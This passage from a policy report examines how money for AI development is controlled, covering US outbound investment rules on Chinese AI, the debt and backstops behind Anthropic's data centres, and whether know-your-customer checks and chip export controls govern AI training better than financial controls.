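The ban would also end reports on AI deals, which officials use to learn which Chinese companies attract American money and who invests in them. Honest investors would stop making the deals, and anyone who continued would not report them. The government would give up information to stop the money, as it does when it freezes a suspect's bank account.

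Even the wider ban would leave large exceptions. The National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) predicts that it would mainly affect private companies, including those about to go public, and investments with governance rights, because publicly traded shares would remain exempt. The proposal would also add an exception for bank lending, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

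### American investment before and after the rules

American investors were once important to Chinese AI start-ups. *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 deals (17%) from 2015 to 2021. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the total.

The real American share was lower than 37%, because the $40.2 billion includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals. If an American firm put $10 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counted. The figures also leave out what large companies such as Alibaba spent on AI from their own revenue.

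American investment in China then fell sharply, well before the rules took effect in January 2025. Venture investment dropped 71%, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to figures from the data company PitchBook that Reuters reported in August 2023. By then, American investors had put only $1.2 billion into Chinese technology start-ups that year. These figures cover much more than AI, but they suggest that most of the withdrawal happened at least a year before the rules took effect.

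China became less attractive to investors in those years because its government had cracked down on technology companies, long Covid lockdowns had hurt the economy, and Chinese start-ups found it harder to list in New York. Higher interest rates also reduced venture investment in many countries.

Some investors may have left because they expected the rules. The US government had been discussing controls for years, and in June 2023 the venture firm Sequoia Capital announced that it would separate from its Chinese business. Counting only changes after January 2025 would miss any such departures. But attributing the whole decline to the rules would be a worse mistake, because investors had many other reasons to leave.

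There is little evidence since January 2025. The Treasury has received about 100 reports, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026). That is about 57 a year over roughly 21 months. For comparison, the Treasury found records of around 318 American deals in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology from 2021 to 2023, or 106 a year.

The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the rules halved the number of deals. The reports leave out exempt deals, deals that investors abandoned because of the ban, and deals that investors should have reported but did not. The Treasury also considered its earlier figure too low and tripled it when estimating the cost of the rules. Neither figure measures how much money was involved.

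Enforcement has only just begun. In its first case, the Treasury imposed a $200,000 penalty for failing to report an AI investment of about $92,000 made through a fund. The penalty was more than twice the investment, which should make other investors careful, including those with small stakes. Congress has asked for annual enforcement reports starting in June 2027, but penalties do not measure whether Chinese developers have less money.

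### Who pays for Chinese AI instead

The Treasury acknowledged in 2024 that investors from other countries, including some that are not American allies, might replace Americans in banned deals. Some American business groups have similarly warned that foreign firms could fill any gap and take market share. The COINS Act directs the government to encourage other countries to adopt similar controls. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that EU members collect information on their companies' investments abroad in the same three technologies, but it did not ban any investments.

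A strong company can have many alternative sources of money. Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, raised money in 2024 from Prosperity7, a fund belonging to Saudi Arabia's state oil company. In March 2025 it received more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) from investors that included state-backed funds in Hangzhou, and more from state investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu. In January 2026 it listed in Hong Kong and raised over $500 million. MiniMax, another developer, listed there the same week and raised a similar amount. Public investors, including Americans, can now trade both companies' shares.

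In January 2025, the month the American rules took effect, China's central government set up a national AI fund with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Two months later it announced a venture fund for advanced technology, which it hopes will attract 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) from local governments and private investors over twenty years. Only part of that money would go to AI.

State money can be harder to use than venture capital. Local governments often expect a company to open offices or create jobs in their area, and officials who fear blame for losses may avoid risky start-ups. American venture firms also have experience building software companies that sell abroad. So the rules may have made capital somewhat more costly or less useful for Chinese start-ups, even if the total amount has not fallen. The Treasury wanted to cause this kind of loss, but nobody has measured it.

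Large companies are a bigger source of funding. Alibaba invested about $800 million in the start-up Moonshot AI by early 2024, for a stake of roughly 36%. In February 2025 it said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is almost $18 billion a year, more than the yearly average of $16 billion raised by all the Chinese AI companies in the Georgetown study together. Much of Alibaba's spending will serve ordinary cloud customers, but a company that can spend this much has little need for foreign venture capital.

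Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and many American funds own them. Alibaba receives no money when one shareholder buys from another, but a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money later. Chinese developers also earn revenue from American customers, which investment rules do not restrict. The Treasury and the White House have discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report cited by Holland & Knight. Disclosure might discourage some customers, but it would not ban the purchases.

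### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a developer that American investors could not have stopped by withdrawing their money. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer used AI to trade shares and had built a computing cluster with about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2021, so DeepSeek started with a rich owner, experienced engineers and access to hardware. It had taken no money from outside investors by January 2025, when its R1 model became famous worldwide.

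Liang had talked to venture capitalists, but they wanted a way to sell their stakes at a profit, and he wanted to do research first. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was American restrictions on advanced chips. He had a reason to sound independent, but his company's lack of outside investors supports what he said about money.

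DeepSeek's success does not show that the investment rules failed. R1 came out less than three weeks after they took effect, too soon for them to have made any difference. The rules could hardly have affected DeepSeek even if they had started years earlier, because it had no American investors.

The rules would not necessarily have banned an American investment either. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 model, on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

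6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3's training compute was about 33 times the reporting threshold but a third of the threshold for a ban. If V3 had been DeepSeek's largest model and had no prohibited use, an American firm could have bought a stake and reported it afterwards. The ban would not have covered one of China's most capable developers, which supports the Treasury's case for changing the threshold.

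DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but that figure assumes rented chips and leaves out earlier experiments and salaries. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $1 billion on servers. If that is roughly right, most other start-ups would need money from the state, a large technology company or the stock market to copy DeepSeek.

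### The withdrawing funder's share and the demand for the work

If a funder that supplied a share *a* of a field's money withdraws, and others replace a fraction *r* of that money, the field loses *a*(1 − *r*) of its funding.

Suppose a funder that supplied 80% of a field's money withdraws, and others replace a tenth of what it gave. The field loses 72% of its budget. Now suppose American investors supplied 37% of the money for Chinese AI start-ups, which is an overestimate. If they withdraw and others replace three quarters of that money, the start-ups lose about 9% of their funding. These examples show why the same policy can cripple one field and barely affect another, though only the 37% comes from data. If replacement funders give more than the original funder withdrew, *r* is greater than 1 and the field gains money, as may eventually have happened with stem cells.

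Replacement funders appear when someone expects to benefit from the work. Patients wanted treatments from stem cells, and California also hoped for a new industry. Investors expect profits from Chinese AI, and the Chinese government considers it important to the country's economic and military strength. These motives can grow stronger when a foreign government tries to stop the work. Gain-of-function research had no paying customers or enthusiastic public, and its main supporters worked for or depended on the government that paused it.

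Replacing withheld money also takes time. California needed more than two years after the vote to sell its first stem-cell bonds. American stem-cell research fell behind in the meantime, though private donors replaced some of the missing money. A delay of two or three years may be valuable if a government uses it to write safety rules, as the United States did during the pathogen pause. Chinese AI developers had less funding left to replace in 2025, because American investors had been leaving for several years and domestic money was already available.

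A government can make withheld money harder to replace if the other funders or the recipients depend on it for something else. American universities depend on federal grants, so the 2025 order on biological research can discourage them from using private money for banned projects. Hangzhou's city government and High-Flyer need nothing comparable from the US Treasury. The COINS Act allows financial sanctions on some Chinese companies, which could deter foreign banks and investors that need access to dollars. A developer that borrows in yuan and has a Chinese owner could still pay its engineers, although it might struggle to buy foreign equipment.

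## Who pays for frontier AI training

Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, but their money comes from shareholders, customers, suppliers, banks and investment funds in many countries. Lenders would rather finance chips and data centres, which they can repossess and rent to someone else, than particular training runs. They know which company is the tenant but have little reason to find out what computations it runs.

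A saver can help pay for a training run without knowing it. Suppose a nurse's pension fund puts some of her contributions into a private credit fund, which lends directly to companies instead of buying their bonds on the public market. The credit fund lends to a special purpose vehicle, a company created for one transaction, which buys chips and leases them to an AI developer. The developer trains a model on the chips and pays the rent with money from sales or shareholders.

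### The cost of a run and the cost of a data centre

AI developers rarely disclose what a training run costs. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4 used about $40 million of chips and energy. That figure counts only the part of the chips' working life that the run used up. Buying all the chips would have cost about $800 million. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate. That figure is still a reasonable guess for the largest runs of 2026, but it is an extrapolation.

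Developers also spend a lot on experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that less than half of that went on the final training runs of released models.

Data centres cost far more than a training run. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) is a case study of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. It found $34.5 billion of debt for chips that draw just over a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large power station produces, and about $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres. That comes to roughly $45 billion of debt per gigawatt, and the full cost is higher where developers add their own money. A $1 billion training run would be about 2% of that $45 billion.

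Lenders have good reasons to finance data centres rather than training runs. A data centre brings in rent for years, and if the tenant stops paying, the lender can sell the equipment or find another tenant. A training run produces a model, which a competitor may surpass within months and a bank would struggle to sell. Shareholders are better placed to take that risk because they share in the profits if the model succeeds.

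A company can use the same chips to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. A lender who finances a data centre is therefore also paying for training capacity, even if nobody mentioned training when the loan was made.

The difference in cost also affects how much money controls would have to take. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Under the earlier feasibility condition, controls would have to take more than 99% of that to stop the company from paying for a $1 billion run. Much of the money is already promised to suppliers, so the surplus is smaller. Even so, taking enough of a developer's money to stop a single run on existing chips looks about as hard as stopping a cheap bomb plot. A much larger run, which needs a new data centre, depends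 more on outside money.

### Shareholders, including foreign states

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon had committed $50 billion in February, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank had committed $30 billion each. If these commitments were part of the same round, as they appear to be, the three investors supplied 90% of it. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power or chips to AI developers, so some of their investment is likely to come back to them as sales.

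OpenAI's latest round is much smaller. It had raised about $11 billion by 6 November and may reach $20 billion, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. OpenAI had originally wanted at least $30 billion.

Anthropic sold shares to the public two weeks later and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that should go to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the rest to its founders. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were for sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, so the company could have sold almost all of the shares with a seventh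 of that demand.

Some shareholders are foreign states or companies they back. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, was one of two lead investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. The Abu Dhabi investor MGX took part in OpenAI's November round, according to two unnamed investors cited in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Nairametrics reports that Humain, a Saudi AI company, put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. These investors may want access to the technology as well as a profit, and an American appeal for restraint might not persuade them.

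The American government has offered more political support than money. President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan involving OpenAI, at the White House in January 2025. However, according to an essay in the magazine Palladium, the government was neither guarantor nor customer, unlike in the Apollo programme. China's government finances developers and data centres directly.

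### Customers and the cash of large technology companies

Customers are now a major source of money for frontier AI training. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The figure comes from the company's share-sale filing, but companies normally publish such interim results before a full audit. In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing, which covers both training and serving customers. Hindustan Times reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June.

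A developer that can pay for training from its sales depends less on investors. Its customers could refuse to buy, but they are paying for a model that already exists, and few are likely to ask what the next model will be.

Google and Meta train their own models and can pay for much of the work from other businesses, such as advertising. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital expenditure plans of four companies for 2026:

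| Company | Planned capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

These are forecasts, and they cover ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses as well as AI. The total also mixes different years. Microsoft's $170 billion is for its financial year ending in June 2027, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

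Spending on this scale has begun to exceed what the companies earn. Google, Meta and Amazon together had free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was minus $45.2 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion.

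The companies are borrowing to cover the gap. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Someone who buys an Alphabet bond is lending to the whole company, so the money may pay for a search engine, a data centre or a training run. A bondholder who objected to the training run could not withhold money from it alone.

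### Suppliers that lend to their own customers

Anthropic's suppliers are also among its largest backers. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and that both have promised more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* instead lists at least $13 billion from Amazon and a commitment of up to $40 billion from Google. Anthropic can also borrow up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through notes that the lender can exchange for shares.

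Much of this money will return to the suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Estimates of its total commitments vary, presumably because they count different agreements. One estimate is $417 billion, counting only commitments made since the end of 2025. Daily Sabah gives more than $500 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion. On any of these estimates, the suppliers would lose large orders if Anthropic stopped growing.

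### How lenders paid for a gigawatt of chips

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI identified almost $50 billion of debt behind the plan, none of which Anthropic borrowed directly.

Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years. TPUs are AI chips that Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. It uses the rent to pay the interest and gradually repay the debt. The racks serve as collateral in case Anthropic stops paying.

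Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, and its competitor Blackstone and several global banks joined them. The lenders committed $34.5 billion, which they release in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so that the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize. About $24 billion should be paid out by summer 2027. The lenders were free to refuse before they signed, but now they can normally withhold a payment only if the borrower has broken the loan's terms.

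The vehicle divided the debt into tranches, which are slices with different interest rates and rights to repayment:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom then covers what the vehicle still owes on A1 and A2, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Suppose the vehicle owes $20 billion on A1 and A2 and $4.5 billion on B when Anthropic stops paying, and the racks sell for $8 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders receive the $8 billion, Broadcom pays them the other $12 billion, and the B lenders get nothing.

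Broadcom supports $30 billion of borrowing without supplying the money upfront. It does so because it profits when Anthropic uses more Broadcom chips. Lenders accept its promise because Broadcom has a longer record than Anthropic and earns money from many customers.

The interest rates give some idea of what Broadcom's backstop is worth. The B tranche pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2, which on $24 billion would come to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on the backstop's value, because A2 lenders also benefit from being repaid first. Anthropic could easily have afforded that sum, which is about 2% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But it's unclear whether lenders would have supplied the other $30 billion at any reasonable rate without the backstop, since they lent only $4.5 billion without it.

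### How lenders paid for the buildings

Anthropic also needs buildings for the chips. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres. They will lease these to Fluidstack, which runs computing infrastructure and will supply the capacity to Anthropic. At each site, the project company owns the building, and the lenders can claim it if the rent stops.

Google plays the same role for the buildings as Broadcom does for the chips. At Lake Mariner, a site in New York State that accounts for $3.2 billion of the debt, Google can pay Fluidstack's missed rent and take over the lease, or end the lease by paying a sum towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. Google's support begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the building. They charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch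 AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

The developers contribute land, permits and a grid connection, and the connection is often the hardest to obtain. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which sponsor three of the sites, started as bitcoin miners and already had large power supplies. Because Anthropic used several developers, it did not have to wait for one company to build everything, and it could probably have continued with four sites if one had pulled out.

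### Who could have refused

Each participant could have refused, but they differ in how much they know and how easily someone else could replace them. The last two columns of this table are judgements based on each participant's role in the deals.

| Participant | What it knows about the use of the chips | Who could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Pension savers and insurance customers | Almost nothing, and they rarely choose individual loans | Other savers |
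| Apollo, Blackstone and the banks | The tenant, the equipment and the lease | Other lenders, perhaps at higher rates |
| Broadcom | The chips ordered and their delivery dates | A few large companies, or lenders willing to go without a backstop |
| Google | The chips, and much about Anthropic's plans as its investor and supplier | Another chip supplier or a rich cloud company |
| TeraWulf and the other site developers | The tenant and the power supply | Other owners of sites with power, after some delay |
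| Fluidstack | How much power the chips draw, and perhaps when Anthropic is training | Other data-centre operators |
| Anthropic | What it trains and how much computing it uses | Another AI developer, which could rent the chips |

The companies that know most about the training also have the most to gain from it. Google and Broadcom sell the equipment, and Google owns part of Anthropic. A pension fund has much less at stake in any one loan and could lend elsewhere. But it knows little about the training, and another fund can replace it. A lender could require in the loan contract that large training runs be reported, but it would have little commercial reason to do so as long as the rent is paid.

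A later deal suggests that the lenders are replaceable. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide another $63 billion to fund Broadcom chips for Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Apollo had led the first deal but was not among the lenders named in the second, which was almost twice as large. About $43.5 billion of the new money is senior debt, according to two unnamed sources.

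### Few borrowers and many lenders

Equity funding for AI is highly concentrated. Venture capital investors worldwide put $332.9 billion into private companies in the first quarter of 2026 and $227.4 billion in the second, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026). Bacudo's *US AI megadeals drive global VC to USD $331 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI received $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second. These four rounds made up 42% of the half-year total.

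The three laboratories' share of AI funding must be higher than their share of KPMG's totals, which include companies in every other field. AI start-ups received 53% of global venture money in 2025, according to PitchBook figures in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). If that share rose to 75% in the first half of 2026, the three laboratories received about 57% of AI funding. These figures leave out most debt and everything that Google and Meta spend on their own models.

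The few borrowers draw on many kinds of lender. AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* lists banks, insurers, private credit funds, property funds, pension funds, mutual funds and individual investors among those exposed to data-centre debt. The institute, which is critical of the AI industry, wants the government to consider making pension funds sell such investments. This rule is meant to protect savers from losses, but it would also remove one source of money for AI. Other lenders could still buy the debt, though probably at a lower price.

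Backstops are more concentrated, because a company can offer one only if lenders trust it to pay tens of billions of dollars. Broadcom and Google supported Anthropic's deals, and Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Partners With Wall Street Bigwigs To Forge $63B Deal* says Nvidia made similar arrangements in 2026. AMD, another chip designer, is among the companies supporting Meta's plan to borrow $95 billion, according to Finance.ua. Amazon and Microsoft are also rich enough to offer backstops. There is no published count of the companies able to do this, but a realistic estimate is perhaps ten, nearly all of them American companies that make money from AI.

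Having many lenders therefore protects developers less than it seems to. Palladium cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that data centres worldwide will need about $2.9 trillion through 2028, roughly half of it from outside the largest cloud companies. Palladium argues that nearly all this outside money depends on the same few companies' ability to pay. If lenders lost confidence in Broadcom, dozens might withdraw at once, even if each decided independently. The credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it backed several such deals in quick succession.

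### Deals that lenders have turned down

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Lenders had supported Anthropic's plan when the company was much smaller, and its annualised revenue had since passed $47 billion. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone called their deal the first step in a platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At that deal's price, the chips alone would cost nearly $700 billion.

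The conclusion is based on one company, Anthropic, which then grew faster than almost anyone expected. Lenders' willingness to back it doesn't show that they would back a weaker developer, or that they could finance every developer's plans at once.

Borrowing has since become harder. More than 30 bankers, fund managers and others involved in data-centre deals all told Bloomberg, for its October article *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, that raising money had become significantly more difficult in recent months. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank was close to its limit for lending to the sector, and some insurers had reached or were approaching theirs. An analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities suggested that the problem may soon be finding buyers for more risk from the "same handful" of companies that provide backstops.

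Some investors have already refused to finance certain AI chips and data centres. Michael Arougheti, chief executive of the investment firm Ares, said the firm would not join loans for chips because he did not know how to judge how fast the technology loses value, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026). Carlyle, another investment firm, has passed on several recent deals, and KKR avoids data centres in remote places, which would be hard to reuse. A hedge fund turned down a deal because the tenant could leave if construction ran more than three months late.

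Other lenders have charged more. Infobae reports that the yield on the best-rated data-centre bonds rose from less than 5% in early 2026 to about 7%, and that Bloomberg had counted at least 18 riskier financings with yields of 10% or more. Each extra percentage point on a $5 billion loan costs $50 million a year. Anthropic or Google could absorb that, but it could ruin a small company that borrows to buy chips and rents them out. Bloomberg reports that Elon Musk has warned that hundreds of such companies could fail.

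So far, the evidence supports Epoch AI's conclusion for the strongest developers. Anthropic's $63 billion deal and its record share sale both came during the downturn, and OpenAI still raised $11 billion, though it wanted more. The conclusion is less secure for smaller companies and for plans that require hundreds of billions of dollars in new debt each year.

The lenders who refused gave financial reasons, such as chips that lose value and tenants who can leave, and did not mention the danger of the models. But politics can affect those calculations. Hindustan Times attributes part of the change in mood during OpenAI's fundraising to fears of new obstacles to data-centre construction after the US midterm elections in November. Investors who care only about repayment may still hold back if they expect a government to restrict what they are funding.

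## Controlling money compared with controlling chips

The lenders behind a data centre know who rents it but learn little about what the tenant computes. Governments can regulate AI training more directly by controlling the chips and data centres it runs on, an approach called compute governance. Compute governance is better for stopping or measuring a training run, mainly because a developer can replace a lender much more easily than ten thousand chips. Financial controls are more useful for finding out who is behind a purchase.

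### Four properties of chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties make chips easier to control than anything else a developer needs.

Chips are detectable because frontier training takes thousands of them, in a data centre that uses a lot of power. The paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Algorithms are much harder to withhold once someone has published them. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

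Third, chips are quantifiable, because officials can count them and each model has a known speed. Finally, very few companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in this supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under international export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

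Sastry and colleagues compared chips with data, algorithms and talent, but not with money, so the last row of this table is a judgement based on how AI developers raise funds.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
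| Money | Medium | Low | High | Low for loans, high for backstops |

Money is even easier to count than chips, but it is a poor measure of AI training because a cloud contract can pay for other work and efficiency gains keep changing how much training a dollar buys. Large payments are fairly easy to detect because banks keep records of them, but those records rarely show what the buyer will compute.

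A developer can replace lost funding more easily than lost chips, even though a bank can refuse a loan as firmly as a data centre can disconnect a customer. If a developer loses 10,000 chips worth $300 million, it has to get more from a handful of suppliers, and a government can give all of them the same instructions. If it loses a $300 million loan, money from any other lender would serve the same purpose.

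Backstops are an exception, because few companies can make such promises to lenders. But several that can, such as Broadcom and Google, also supply the chips, so a government that regulated their backstops would in effect be regulating the chip industry.

### What each company can see

Suppose a banned developer uses a front company to obtain 8,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre. The chip maker sees an order, a chip model and a delivery address, but may lose track of the chips once a distributor resells them. The bank that handles the payment sees who paid whom, and perhaps an invoice for "servers". A lender sees the borrower's accounts, the lease and the collateral. The lender also has good reason to check that the chips exist and where they are, because it may have to seize them.

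The data-centre operator or cloud provider sees the most. It knows how many chips the customer uses, how they are connected and how long they run. But it usually can't read the customer's code or data, so it has to infer what the computing is for. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to read either.

### Know-your-customer checks for computing

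*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to check their largest AI customers, much as banks check their customers. A provider would have to identify the customer, its directors, and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would also ask for a general description of the project and watch for use that doesn't match.

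The checks would apply only above a threshold of total computing, which Egan and Heim suggest setting initially at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, so they could estimate the total without looking at the customer's work. They would warn customers at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any who reached it without passing the checks.

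Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations and a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at full speed, they would reach the threshold in 23 days, with warnings after about 12 and 19 days. Real training might achieve 40% of full speed and take 58 days. A provider that counted only chip-hours would therefore run its checks earlier than necessary, which is probably safer than running them too late.

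Providers would report only customers who fit a high-risk profile that the government defines. Warning signs could include being on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, a request for far more computing than today's best models need, or money of unclear origin. A customer that could not explain its funding might lose access, so this chip control would include a financial check.

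Egan and Heim take several lessons from banking, some of them from its failures:

- Rules need penalties. American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.
- Customers avoid known thresholds. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people split their money into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could similarly split a project among several providers.
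- Shell companies hide owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American rule on reporting company ownership would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.
- Compliance is expensive. Financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on it in 2022.

Customer checks may work better for cloud providers than for banks, where they have intercepted very little criminal money. A bank has to find a few suspicious customers among millions, while a cloud provider would have perhaps a few dozen customers above the threshold. A training run is also harder to split than a cash deposit, because the chips have to exchange data quickly and work best in one connected cluster. Providers would still need to compare customer lists to catch anyone who splits a run between them to stay below the threshold, and Egan and Heim warn that American competition law might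 hinder this.

The scheme has a bigger gap when a company trains on its own chips, because the company, Google for example, would be checking itself. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies could also keep records of their internal use, but leave the details to further research.

### Chip exports to China in 2025 and 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing requirements worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule, but in May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

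The United States then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, the chips had to be independently tested in the United States, and they faced a 25% tariff on the way to China.

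BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", and many did not reach their buyers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported in May that the approved firms had held back from buying after guidance from the Chinese government, which wants them to use Chinese chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to late October. But about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland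 China, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to the country. It has not explained why. By then, Beijing was limiting legal imports of the H200 at least as much as Washington was.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many chips enter China illegally. The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the 2024 number at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring.

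The range is too wide to calculate an interception rate for chips, and the estimate is too old to describe 2026, when Chinese companies could get some of the same chips legally. As a rough guide to scale, though, it shows that a government's licensing decisions can matter more than how well it catches smugglers. In about six months, BIS approved roughly six times as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a year of smuggling.

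### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers.

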